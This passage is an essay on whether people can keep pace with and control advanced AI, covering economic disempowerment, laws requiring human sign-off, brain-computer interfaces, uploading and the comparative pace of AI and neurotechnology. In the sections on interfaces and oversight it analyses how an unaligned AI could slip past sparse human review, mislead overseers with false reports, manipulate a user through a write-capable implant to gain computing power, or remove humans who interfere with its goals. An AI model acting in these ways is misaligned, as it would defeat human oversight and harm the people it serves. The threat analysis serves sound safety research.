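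His main conclusion is more about AI systems than about hybrids. He expects selection to favour "selfish" systems, meaning those whose behaviour spreads them at the expense of humans, intentionally or not. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, applies the word even to AI that helps people develop smarter systems that happen to be harder to understand. His conclusion needs separate support, because a firm could remove every person from its decisions and still run on harmless software.

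*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from firms to society as a whole. It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. If AI does the work, households lose the income that now lets them shape what is produced. States that rely on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to their citizens, as already happens in some countries that rely on oil revenue.

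Kulveit and colleagues add two pressures that the simple growth argument leaves out, neither of which requires an AI system that seeks power. First, employers of people must respect minimum wages and safety rules and pay social security contributions. AI systems carry few such costs, so the law makes people more expensive relative to AI. Second, once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it, which leaves firms with fewer skilled people to hire.

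*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt because people who have lost their income may strike or vote for restrictions, and either could slow the technology. Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance and policing could make protest less effective, but a government would need to have these in place before the protests began.

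### Losing a job and losing power

The replicator equation describes only which kind of firm grows, so the selection argument does not prove that competition would leave people powerless. People can still fully own a firm that makes its decisions without them. If the shipping owner stops approving routes, she no longer has that task, but she still owns the ships and will probably be richer.

Human-reliant firms could also grow wealthier while their market share shrinks. Suppose the 5-point gap arises because they grow by 3 per cent a year and their competitors by 8 per cent. After 50 years they would hold only 8 per cent of the market but be about 4.5 times as large as when they started. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction for people. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence over what the economy does but stay well off, perhaps better off than today. In absolute disempowerment,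 they struggle to meet basic needs.

The selection argument supports only the conclusion that people will lose their jobs wherever they cost a firm more than they contribute. For them to lose their resources and power as well, two further claims must hold. The first is that their income depends on their work, or that they will lose the machines they own. The second is that political power follows wealth. Kulveit and colleagues argue for these claims, which are convincing for someone who lives on wages and owns little, but less so for someone who owns ships. People who lose their jobs no longer keep pace in the sense of staying useful, but they lose control only if the further claims hold too.

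### Laws that require a human decision

The obvious way to protect the job is to require it by law. If every shipping line must have a person approve large changes, they all face the same delay and the growth gap closes. This works only if the law covers every serious competitor and the person actually decides whether to approve each change.

The second condition is harder to secure, because firms would still compete on the cost of complying. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 decisions a day that need a signature. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 21 people working eight hours, while spending 15 seconds on each would take one person just over four hours. Both approaches satisfy a law that requires only a signature, but the second costs far less.

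Something like this has happened in air defence. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a Human Rights Watch report on systems that shoot down incoming missiles and rockets and give the operator only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. They also describe an American plan to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person must give the order to fire, to "on the loop", where a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong.

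A better law would test whether reviewers catch mistakes. Inspectors could add known mistakes to the work under review and fine firms whose staff approved them, which would discourage the 15-second signature. This would help only where people can still find the mistakes, and it wouldn't restrain competitors abroad. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation to fall behind countries that give more power to AI. Legal protection should therefore hold up best for work that has to happen locally, such as hearing a court case, and worst for work that a foreign firm or army can do faster.

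### Customers who prefer people

Some customers will pay to have a human do the work. Chess fans, for example, still follow the human champions even though engines play better. In such cases a human is part of what the customer is buying, so a machine can't replace the person by doing the task better.

This means the growth gap shrinks as human-reliant firms become rarer, because those that remain can concentrate on the customers who care most about human involvement. If the gap closes when these firms hold 10 per cent of the market, their share stops falling there. The human part then survives in a niche whose size depends on how many people want it and how much they can afford.

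Kulveit and colleagues worry that people who have lost their wages will have less to spend on other people's work. They also expect tastes to change as AI supplies affection, patience and personal tuition at a scale no human can match. A preference for human work can't protect the parts of the work that buyers never see. Someone who loves handmade furniture may not care who planned the route of the ship that brought it. Customer preference also can't protect human roles in an army, because an army has no customers.

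### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage, a well-known idea in economics, is a reason to think that people would still find work alongside machines that are better at everything. Two parties can gain from trade if each does the work that requires it to give up the least. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary is still better off hiring him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery.

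The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. Suppose an AI system writes 100 reports an hour and a person writes one. If chips are scarce and the AI could instead do design work worth $5,000 an hour, each report it writes costs $50 in lost design work, so an hour of the person's work is worth up to $50. If anyone can run another copy of the AI for $2 an hour, a report costs 2 cents, and an hour of the person's work is worth at most that. The person has a comparative advantage in writing reports in both cases, but can live on it only while machine time stays scarce.

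Sotala and Yampolskiy illustrate the point with the economic historian Gregory Clark's account of British horses. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine took over much of the hauling. "There was always a wage at which all these horses could have remained employed", Clark wrote, but it would not have paid for their feed. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that the argument from trade depends on the stronger party keeping its partner. The stronger party might prefer to remove the partner and use the space for a better one, as people do when they fell a forest to build houses.

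But horses owned nothing and could not vote, so their fate is better evidence about wages than about people with other income.

### Living from ownership

If people can't earn a living from work, they might live on what they own. Hanson argues that we should care less about what AI systems want and more about whether they obey the law and respect property. Another economist, James Miller, summarizes Hanson's view by comparing humanity to a pensioner. Young workers could in principle band together and take the savings of the old, but they don't, and AI might likewise let humanity live off its savings. Even a small share could be plenty, since 1 per cent of an economy that had grown a thousandfold would be ten times as much as the whole world produces today.

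Under this reply, people would lose their jobs but keep their resources. It holds if people own enough before their wages disappear, and if whoever could take their property continues to respect it. The comparison with pensioners is weakest on the second condition. Today's workers have reason to respect pensioners' property because they expect to grow old themselves and many of the old are their parents. AI systems would have neither reason, and Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that they would keep people around once people had almost no power. They also note that AI systems may not need to steal. A system that understood people much better than they understood it could sell them addictive goods, or lead them through a series of bad but legal bargains, until they had almost nothing left.

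People could also keep all their savings and still be unable to afford what they need if AI firms bid up the prices of land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues see this as one route to absolute disempowerment.

Most people own too little to retire on, so the state would have to tax the machines and share out the proceeds. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that such taxes could support the human population for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Taxing work makes a government depend on its citizens, and replacing their wages with state payments would reverse that dependence. The oil states they cite support this only in part. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and still taxes its people. Its example suggests that ownership and redistribution work best where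 people set up the institutions while they still have bargaining power.

### Agreement among competitors

All of this assumes that the competition continues. Hendrycks himself accepts that economic and global coordination on an unprecedented scale could thwart natural selection. Bostrom concluded in 2004 that under some conditions only a worldwide policy that changed which traits were advantageous would be enough. Competitors could keep building AI but agree to keep people in certain decisions and jointly accept the resulting losses.

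Such an agreement has to include every important party and catch violators before they gain much. Sotala and Yampolskiy are doubtful about both. Countries have found it very hard to cooperate on nuclear disarmament and climate change, and AI development is easier to hide than a weapons programme that needs large plants. Removing a human reviewer would be even harder to detect, because the firm or ministry would look the same from outside. They also report Shulman's hopeful suggestion that AI systems could act as inspectors that reveal only treaty violations, so that states need not fear for their secrets.

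How quickly the inspectors would have to work again depends on how much faster the cheats grow than everyone else. A group of cheats that starts with 1 per cent of the market needs about 92 years to reach half of it if it grows 5 percentage points a year faster, and about nine years if it grows 50 points faster. An agreement to keep people in charge of slow work, such as granting building permits, could survive a good deal of cheating. In air defence, where operators already have only seconds, one side might not learn that the other had cheated until missiles had been launched.

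## Whether a slower human mind could still direct the whole

A firm that removes people from its decisions still needs a source of goals, and Musk thinks this leaves people a role that doesn't depend on speed or skill. When Lex Fridman asked him on his podcast what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, Musk said there was some argument for humans "as a source of will". A tiny human part could steer a merged mind by supplying its goals, as a rudder steers a ship.

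### The limbic system and the cortex

Musk's model is the relationship between the cortex and the limbic system, a loose name for structures deep in the brain that are involved in emotion, motivation and memory. He says the cortex is much smarter but works largely to keep the limbic system happy by finding the food and sex it craves. In his account, phones and computers already form a third layer that serves the other two. His example is Tinder, which uses a great deal of computing power to serve sexual desire. He suggests that a far more capable AI could join the same chain and, "in a benign scenario", simply try to make the human limbic system happy.

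Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017), an essay by Tim Urban that draws on interviews with Musk, is the fullest written version. Musk told him that with a close enough connection the AI "would be you", and would relate to your cortex as your cortex relates to your limbic system. Urban imagines that someone whose AI layer had just solved a problem would say "I got it", just as a hungry person says "I'm hungry" and doesn't blame the limbic system. A disagreement with the AI would feel like an internal conflict. Urban admits that the idea made sense to him one night, but that he couldn't explain it to a friend the next day.

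Musk thinks a low-bandwidth link keeps the AI separate from people, and that a separate AI is more likely to turn against them. Urban objected that even an interface to the whole brain would leave people thinking vastly more slowly than computers. Musk agreed, but said that more bandwidth was still "directionally correct".

His analogy contains two claims, that a slow mind can direct a fast one and that the fast one will go along with it.

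### Thirty-six kilobytes a day

At the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate, a person who did nothing but give instructions for an eight-hour day would produce

10 × 8 × 3,600 = 288,000 bits

or 36 kilobytes. At the typist's rate this is about 57,600 words, the length of a short novel. Musk's own estimate is lower. He reckons that people communicate less than one bit a second averaged over 24 hours, which comes to at most 86,400 bits, or under 11 kilobytes.

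This is plenty for giving directions. Choosing one plan out of a million takes 20 bits, or two seconds, so the eight-hour budget covers 14,400 such choices. The plan can have any amount of detail, because the bits only have to identify it. Jiang points out that people rely on this all the time. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn, while practised movements, the spinal cord and the feel of the cube guide the fingers. A few words can convey a lot in conversation because the speakers share a language, a history and a situation. Musk says much the same about memes, which compress information for anyone who already knows the template.

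So the shipping owner may need only a sentence to say that her crews' safety comes before delivery dates. A faithful system with enough information about her business could apply this to ten thousand vessels and fill in what she left out roughly as she would have.

Checking that it did so takes far more. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby explained why in the 1950s with his law of requisite variety. To keep an outcome within bounds, a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are disturbances that call for different responses. A goalkeeper who can only dive left or right can't cover shots aimed at three places. Measured in bits, the law reads

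variety left in the outcome ≥ variety of the disturbances − variety of the responses

A system that is faithful to its owner's goals deals with most disturbances, such as storms, strikes and changes in fuel prices, before they reach her. If the system is unfaithful, its own actions become the disturbance, and she needs responses as varied as the actions it can take.

Suppose the system makes a million decisions a day and describes each one in 100 words, or about 500 bits. At 45 bits a second, the top of Zheng and Meister's range for reading, the person overseeing it could read about 2,600 descriptions in eight hours, roughly a quarter of 1 per cent. Random checks would probably still expose clumsy sabotage. If one decision in a thousand were harmful, she could expect to read about two or three of them, and would miss them all only about 7.5 per cent of the time. But if the system needed only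 one harmful decision, she would have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it. Even these odds assume that the descriptions are true and that she recognises harm when she reads about it.

Ashby's law also suggests some ways around this problem. She can limit what the system can do, for instance by letting it reroute ships but not spend money. She can have other machines check it, but then she has to trust them. She can also order everything to stop, which takes a single bit, but she still has to know when to give the order.

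A faster link would ease the problem only for a while, just as enhancing the brain only delays the decline of its share. Musk told Fridman that human output might rise by three orders of magnitude, maybe six. But 20 doublings of the machine's ability would cancel even a millionfold gain. The pseudonymous blogger niplav makes the same objection in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*.

### Where the comparison with the brain fails

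The second claim, that the faster part will serve the slower one, holds in the brain for reasons that don't carry over to an AI. The limbic system and the cortex evolved together. Musk describes the limbic parts as primitive ones that even reptiles have, but reptiles also have a counterpart of the cortex, and both parts went on changing. The two parts also share one body, whereas an AI in a data centre would keep running if its user starved. An animal whose cortex ignored hunger would starve and leave no descendants, so evolution had a very long time to weed out cortices that served the limbic system badly.

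The cortex has no other body to move to, and it can't get rid of the limbic system and carry on. But niplav argues that an AI with its own goals would have a reason to remove any human who could interfere with them, since most goals are easier to reach without interference. Niplav calls the comparison of humans to the limbic system "leaky" because the two brain regions don't behave like separate optimisers with different goals, one smarter than the other.

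Besides sending signals to the cortex, the limbic system helps set the levels of chemicals such as dopamine, which affect how the cortex handles attention, learning and motivation. An implant would not give a person this kind of influence over an AI unless engineers had built the AI so that her signals shaped its learning. Building it that way would be alignment work, much of which could be done with a keyboard instead of an implant.

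Even in the brain, the cortex serves the limbic system imperfectly. People diet, take vows of celibacy and use contraception, which satisfies the urge for sex but prevents the reproduction that the urge evolved to produce. If an AI related to us as the cortex relates to the limbic system, we should expect it to satisfy our urges in ways we wouldn't have chosen. An implant would let it do this by stimulating the brain directly. Musk describes Neuralink's device as a general input-output device and says that emotions are electrical signals like any others. When researchers in the 1950s let rats stimulate their own reward circuits by pressing a lever, some pressed it thousands of times an hour.

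### Merging with an aligned AI, or with an unaligned one

niplav, a critic of merging as a safety measure who claims to be neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher, argues that an implant adds little if the AI already pursues its user's goals. Someone at a keyboard can probably do everything an implanted user can, such as giving the AI feedback or inspecting its workings, only more slowly. If the AI doesn't pursue the user's goals, niplav argues, talking to it faster won't change its goals, and the implant connects it to the brain of the person who is supposed to restrain it. A reply posted under *Brain computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI* also objects to this connection, calling it simply "bad" to give unaligned AI systems access to your neural state.

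People have some defences against manipulation by speech, because their ancestors lived among others who tried it. Niplav doubts that the brain has similar defences against hostile signals sent directly to its neurons, and adds that it has no sealed compartments to contain the damage. An AI that could write to its user's brain might get her to give it more computing power or access to factories.

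How much this matters depends on the device. The implants that let paralysed people speak or move a cursor only read brain activity. Niplav accepts that a read-only link rules out this kind of takeover, though the AI would learn about human psychology faster. An AI could still mislead its user through what it shows her, including the output of tools meant to reveal its workings, but it could do that to anyone at a screen. The extra danger comes from writing to the brain, which the mergers that Musk and Kurzweil describe would need. Engineers could limit the device to a few brain regions and a few bits of data, but that would make it less useful.

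Writing to the brain would also weaken Jiang's safeguard, which is that the user approves what the computer has decoded. If the same device can produce a feeling of agreement, the shipping owner might approve a plan she would have refused without the implant, and she would have no way of noticing.

Urban expects a giant "brain security" industry to grow up in response, because good people have always fought back against new dangers and outnumbered the people who cause them. This is a fair answer about criminals, but it is less convincing about an AI that is more capable than the security firms and that the user has let in on purpose. The protection would have to be out of the AI's reach, perhaps a fixed hardware limit on stimulation and a tamper-proof record of every pulse. That seems feasible, but the record would contain only what the device had sent, and someone would still have to work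 out how the pulses had affected the user's thinking.

### Conveying what people want

The dilemma assumes that an AI is either aligned or not, but real systems may fall somewhere in between. Engineers might build one that serves people but often misjudges what they want. Musk's case for bandwidth is most plausible for such a system. He told Fridman to imagine wanting to make a plant happy when the plant "is not saying a lot". Someone in that position already wants to help and lacks only information. A close link between people and the AI could supply some of it.

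At present people mostly tell an AI whether they approve of an answer, and a yes or no is worth at most one bit. Suppose a device could read a person's reaction on 15 scales, such as amusement, disgust and embarrassment, with ten levels on each. One reaction would then carry up to

15 × log₂ 10 ≈ 50 bits

She wouldn't have to put any of it into words, so the limit on what people can deliberately express might not apply. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists a related proposal to label a large collection of brain recordings with the values and traits they reflect, then train a model on it. In *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?*, an announcement of a July 2026 talk, Bain, McCay and Singh suggest that neurotechnology will produce more data, that neuroscientists will use it to build better models of the brain, and that AI researchers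 could draw on those models.

All this remains speculative. Several of the brain regions most involved in emotion lie deep, while most implants read the motor cortex near the surface. Researchers would also have to learn which patterns of brain activity correspond to disgust and which to amusement. Niplav thinks the brain is unlikely to keep a person's ultimate values separate from her habits and the things she wants only as a means. A patient may flinch at the sight of the scalpel and still want the operation. A system that learned to aim for the signal, instead of what the signal stands for, would have a reason to produce it by stimulating the brain directly.

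So the advocates have a real but modest reply to the first half of the dilemma. After collecting the arguments on both sides, niplav valued BCI research for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before, but still preferred other work. The reply also doesn't require people to merge with machines. If brain data helps, volunteers with read-only devices could provide it, and everyone else would benefit without surgery.

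Niplav also sketches a design in which engineers would replace the part of an AI system that makes long-term plans with a person who has an implant, leaving only short-term planning to the machine. A machine that can't plan far ahead is less able to carry out a scheme of its own. But the combined system would then look ahead only as well as the person does, so it would gain control by giving up ability, as the shipping owner does.

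Musk also hopes that billions of people, each with their own AI extension, will make decisions about the future together, so that no tyrant or company controls all the power. This would help against a tyrant but do much less against a fault that all the extensions shared, which is a serious possibility if a few companies supply them. Spreading AI widely also doesn't require implants, since people can have a personal AI on a phone.

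### Growing into the machine

These problems arise because the person and the AI are still two parties, one of which has to trust the other. Some advocates expect this division to disappear. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose an "exocortex", an artificial extension that works with the brain as seamlessly as the brain's own regions work with each other. As the brain aged, more of the person's personality would move onto the exocortex, so it might be the easiest route to uploading. An exocortex could also let two users share memories or, at the extreme, become one mind, the reverse of what happens when surgeons separate the two halves of a patient's brain.

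The limit of 36 kilobytes a day applies to what a person can express, not to what brain regions can pass to each other, so it would not constrain an exocortex. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the cortex, while Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes. Sotala and Valpola judged that the implants of their time fell several orders of magnitude short of what joining minds would require, and thought that closing the gap was a matter of scaling up. This looks optimistic, since nobody has written even simple knowledge into a brain.

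They also mention that the transfer could fall short because the exocortex might be too small to hold all the important parts of a mind, or might fail to take over essential functions of the regions beneath the cortex. In Musk's picture, those regions include the source of will. A person who had moved everything else across would still depend on them, and the machine part would still take its goals from a small piece of living tissue.

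### One per cent a month

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) thinks that to match machines in the long run we will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely". He thinks the safest method would be gradual. A tiny device would attach to one neuron, learn how the neuron responds to its inputs, and take its place. The process would repeat until no neurons remained. He asks whether the result would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person.

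Chalmers argues that consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or stay during the replacement. If it vanished at a particular step, surgeons could in principle divide that step into ten smaller ones, and then divide again. Eventually, either the change would turn out to be gradual, or a single neuron would make the difference between full consciousness and none, which is very hard to believe. Fading is also strange, because each new part behaves exactly like the old one. A woman whose colour vision had faded to black and white would go on praising the sunset and insist that nothing had changed, so she would be badly out of touch with her own experience. Chalmers concludes that consciousness most likely stays.

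Chalmers's argument about identity concerns a man called Dave, who has 1 per cent of his brain replaced with artificial parts each month. Losing 1 per cent surely doesn't turn Dave into somebody else. The same holds for every later month, so the wholly artificial Dave after 100 months is still Dave. A critic can answer that survival comes in degrees. If each step preserved 99 per cent of what makes him Dave, 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, would remain at the end. Chalmers replies that the brain's ordinary matter also gets replaced over the years, and few people think this is slowly killing them.

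The opposite conclusion seems just as natural if a scanner copies Dave and leaves his brain intact, because most people would say that the living man is Dave and the upload is a copy. It is hard to see why destroying the original should turn the copy into Dave. Chalmers is unsure whether a person would survive uploading that destroys the brain, and would hesitate before agreeing to it, but he is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading. In a 2009 survey he cites, philosophers were asked about the similar case of a teleporter that rebuilds people from new matter, and 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death.

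Both of Chalmers's arguments work best for exact replacements, and an exact replacement of Dave's brain would be no cleverer than Dave. To match a machine, he would have to think faster or in new ways. Running the same mind faster keeps its organisation, so the argument about consciousness should still apply. The arguments are harder to apply to new ways of thinking, because the added parts don't duplicate anything in the original brain. Chalmers thinks the person would survive if the changes came one at a time and each stage followed naturally from the last. But replacement ends once every part has been replaced, while enhancement can continue indefinitely. If each step kept 99 per cent of what was left of the original, less than one part in 20,000 would remain after a thousand steps.

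### If Schneider is right

The philosopher Susan Schneider raises both doubts in *Artificial You* (2019). She thinks it is an open question whether the chips engineers actually build could support consciousness, even if some artificial material could. She also questions the view that a person is a pattern of information. Musk seems to hold this view, since he told Fridman that death is fundamentally a loss of information and that taking a body apart wouldn't matter if none were lost. Schneider objects that a pattern can be copied twice, and the two copies can't both be you. If you are a pattern, large enhancements may also destroy you by changing it, and nobody has said how much change is too much.

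To test the first doubt, Schneider suggests replacing a part of the brain that supports conscious experience with a chip and asking the patient whether anything is missing. A yes would be strong evidence against the chip. A no would be much weaker evidence in its favor, because a patient with Chalmers's perfect replacement would say that nothing was missing whether or not that was true.

Suppose first that Schneider's doubts are mistaken. The shipping owner could then become an upload that runs a thousand times faster than her brain did. In eight hours she would live through 8,000 hours of working time, more than enough to read all of the system's million daily decisions. She would no longer be too slow to supervise the system, at least until it also grew a thousandfold. She would have no link to a foreign mind that could exploit it, though she would still be software that someone could tamper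 with. She could both keep pace with the system in ability and keep control of it.

If Schneider is right about identity, the upload would be a new person with the owner's memories and aims. It might direct the fleet well, but the woman who hoped to keep up would be dead. If Schneider is right about consciousness, the upload would not be conscious at all, and the software would go on enforcing a dead woman's wishes. In either case human goals could still steer the machines, as a will directs an estate. People who took Schneider's warning seriously would stop early enough to keep the living tissue on which their consciousness depends. They would then be in the limbic system's position again, but without the shared body that keeps the cortex serving it.

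Chalmers predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave as they always did, the belief that the process kills people will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". But people with exact replacements would behave as before even if Schneider were right, so satisfied reports from millions of them would not be evidence that the next person would survive.

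## Which arrives first, and what language models changed

Exocortices, gradual replacement and fast links all depend on devices that nobody can build yet, while the AI they would have to match improves every few months. Many critics think AI was always likely to arrive first, because designing a machine from scratch is easier than rebuilding a brain.

### The bird and the 747

At the end of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that the knowledge needed to raise a brain far above the human level would be more than enough to build an AI. He compared the problem to flight. He expected it to be easier to build a 747 than to "scale up an existing bird or graft on jet engines", because anyone who wanted a bird the size of an airliner would first have to learn enough aerodynamics to build the airliner.

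He also argued that the brain didn't evolve to be modified, and that a small change in its chemistry can cause mental illness. He feared that regulators would refuse to allow experiments on people, and that an enhanced person would still need years to learn a field. He thought raising an average person's IQ to 140 would change little, because the world already has such people. Only a mind beyond the cleverest living human would count. He didn't claim to be certain, and wrote that he might switch jobs if someone found an easier and safer way to enhance people.

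If Anyone Builds It makes a narrower point about timing with a cyborg horse that loses to the Model T despite a twenty-year head start. A Model T could do only about 40 to 45 miles an hour, and the fastest racehorses reach about 44 over a quarter of a mile, so a champion could have kept up with the car for about twenty seconds. Horses lost to cars because they tired and needed feeding every day, and because nobody could make them much faster from one year to the next.

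Both comparisons assume that a machine can do the job without copying the animal. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a dialogue about whether the brain's complexity means AI is far off, lists abilities that birds have and aircraft fly without, such as growing new feathers and adapting to damage. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* objects that aircraft still fall well short of birds and insects in energy efficiency and manoeuvrability. Both are right, because the answer depends on the job. A 747 can't land on a branch, but airlines don't need it to. Likewise, people keep an advantage over AI only if the work that matters includes tasks AI can't do.

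Yudkowsky also assumed that nobody could build a mind without understanding how minds work, and language models have made this look doubtful. Engineers trained them to predict text and still can't explain in detail how they work. Although this weakens his reasoning, it strengthens his conclusion that AI would arrive first, because developers didn't need to understand minds before building it.

Nobody could improve a living brain by the same kind of trial and error. Training a network takes an enormous number of small adjustments, and a network that turns out badly costs only money. Vinge's argument that enhancement starts from a mind that already works was also much stronger in 1993, when no machine could hold a conversation.

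### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil expected knowledge of the brain to come first. In 2005 he predicted that tiny robots would scan living brains from the inside during the 2020s, and that scientists would have working models of human intelligence by the middle of that decade. Engineers would use the brain's methods to reach human-level AI by 2029. His 2024 book kept that date and those for later years.

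| Step | Kurzweil's date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Working models of how the brain produces intelligence | mid-2020s | nobody has one |
| Human-level AI | 2029 | not yet due, but plausible |
| Nanobots that link the cortex to the cloud | 2030s | no working device |
| Merger that multiplies human intelligence millions of times | 2045 | depends on the nanobots |

The forecast for AI has held up best. Kurzweil's measure was the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute chats took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The model passed early, but on an easier version of the test than the one in a bet Kurzweil made in 2002, which gives the judges two hours with each contestant.

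Language models are based on artificial neural networks, which began in the 1940s as a rough imitation of nerve cells. But their recent progress came from more computing power, better training methods and trillions of words that people had already written, and there is no comparable archive of brain recordings.

The change of order makes Kurzweil's merger harder to achieve. On his timetable, scientists would have understood the brain before AI reached the human level, and could have used the same knowledge to connect the two soon afterwards. Because AI advanced by learning from text instead, scientists still lack the knowledge they would need to extend the cortex. Even the original timetable left a gap. If human-level AI arrived in 2029 and the link in 2035, and AI kept doubling some measure of its ability every four months, that measure would double 18 times in between, growing by a factor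 of about 260,000.

### Counting neurons, timing tasks

Researchers usually measure progress in implants by how many neurons they can record at once. Stevenson and Kording (2011), in *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis*, found that this number had doubled about every seven years for five decades. Their fit to 56 studies gave a doubling time of 7.4 years, give or take 0.4, according to Musacchio (2026) in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. Stevenson and Kording thought recordings of 1,000 neurons would be possible within about 15 years. Musacchio judges that this has largely come true, mainly through Neuropixels, silicon probes with thousands of recording sites along a thin shank. In one experiment, two probes gave access to more than 6,000 sites in a single mouse, though not all at the same moment.

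Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021) reports that Stevenson had already revised his figure to six years. The post's own fit, which allows progress to speed up, gives 3.6 years. Stevenson then reanalysed the data and got 4.5 to 5.6 years, depending on his assumptions. His lab's running tally, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives about seven years.

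The nearest equivalent for AI is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both put its doubling time at about four months.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon doublings in that time |
|---|---|---|
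| Neurons recorded with electrodes, 2011 fit | 7.4 years | 22 |
| The same, Stevenson's reanalysis | 4.5–5.6 years | 14–17 |
| The same, accelerating curve | 3.6 years | 11 |
| Neurons recorded with light | just under 2 years | about 6 |

Light-based methods are catching up fastest, but not in a form that suits people. In *Physical principles for scalable neural recording*, Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues (2013) compared recordings made with electrodes and with a microscope. The electrodes recorded about 250 neurons at intervals below a millisecond, while the microscope recorded about 100,000 neurons in zebrafish larvae every 1.25 seconds. Zebrafish larvae are transparent, but a human brain scatters light. A reading every 1.25 seconds is also too slow to steer a cursor.

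The right-hand column doesn't measure how many times faster AI is improving than implants, because the units have nothing in common. Recording twice as many neurons doesn't make anyone twice as clever, and it may not even make a decoder much better. Stevenson and Kording found that models of how neurons influence each other predicted a neuron's firing more accurately as more neurons were recorded, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number, so each doubling added the same small improvement. Similarly, a task that takes twice as long isn't necessarily twice as hard.

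The horizon has also become hard to measure. In May 2026 METR called readings above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contained too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next results on 20 November, using longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the new horizon at about a working week and its doubling time at 3.6 months. That figure is second-hand, but it fits the earlier ones.

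The same update includes some encouraging results for people. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on code or mathematics by having a computer check millions of answers, which is much harder when a good answer is a matter of judgement or takes months to confirm. If people keep an advantage in any part of AI research, it is probably in work where answers are this hard to check.

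The energy writer and technologist Ramez Naam thinks the benchmarks mislead for a similar reason. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that testers choose tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier. He reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completed at OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Slower growth would narrow the gap with implants, but the rate would have to be more than ten times slower to close it, even on the accelerating estimate for electrodes.

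### The years spent on trials

The electrode trend follows the best laboratory recordings, mostly in animals, and such devices reach people much later. Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024 and announced permission for its pivotal trial 34 months later. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it would double eight and a half times in that period, growing by a factor of about 360. Neuralink still has to recruit patients, follow them, and submit the results for review.

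All of this applies to people with paralysis. To sell an implant to healthy customers, a company would need new evidence, and regulators would weigh the same risk of bleeding more heavily because the implant would not be treating an illness. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about how regulators treat research on patients, since they do allow experiments, but his argument depends on how they treat research on healthy volunteers.

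Trials also discourage changes to the hardware. The company can keep improving the software, but if it changes the electrodes, it may have to repeat some of the tests. The implant's design is therefore several years old by the time it goes on sale, and the buyer can't replace the implant without another operation. AI developers, by contrast, can release a new model to all their users on the same day.

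### Language models inside the decoder

Language models also help implants, as advocates can point out. The speech systems described earlier use them as a second stage, to turn decoded sounds into likely words. In 2025 researchers trained a single network to convert brain signals into sentences. It learned first from recordings of several tasks and more than one species, then used a language model that handles audio. It got 10.22 per cent of words wrong, compared with 24.69 per cent for the previous method of this kind. The two-stage system that Card and colleagues described in 2026 got under 1 per cent wrong, but it was tested on one man reading sentences aloud, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

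Movement decoders have also improved. Ye, Rizzoglio and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder*, trained a network on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and people, and it improved decoding on eight other tasks. They doubt a larger version would solve the remaining problems. Electrodes pick up different neurons in each brain, and subjects in these experiments tend to repeat the same few movements, so extra recordings add less variety than one might expect.

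Angle explains the limit by distinguishing model-limited systems, where the recording contains the answer and better software could find it, from information-limited systems, where the recording doesn't contain the answer. Software can restore a blurred stop sign because all stop signs have the same wording, but it can only invent the words on a blurred sign that shows live traffic news. The point is sound, though Angle has a commercial reason to stress it because his company sells hardware that records more.

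His example is the Stentrode, an electrode array that doctors place inside a blood vessel to avoid opening the skull. He puts its data rate below 1 bit a second. Speech at 150 words a minute carries 12.5 bits a second on the typist's scale used earlier. If the user supplied 1 bit each second, a language model would have to supply the other 11.5, and about 8 per cent of the information in the speech attributed to the user would come from her.

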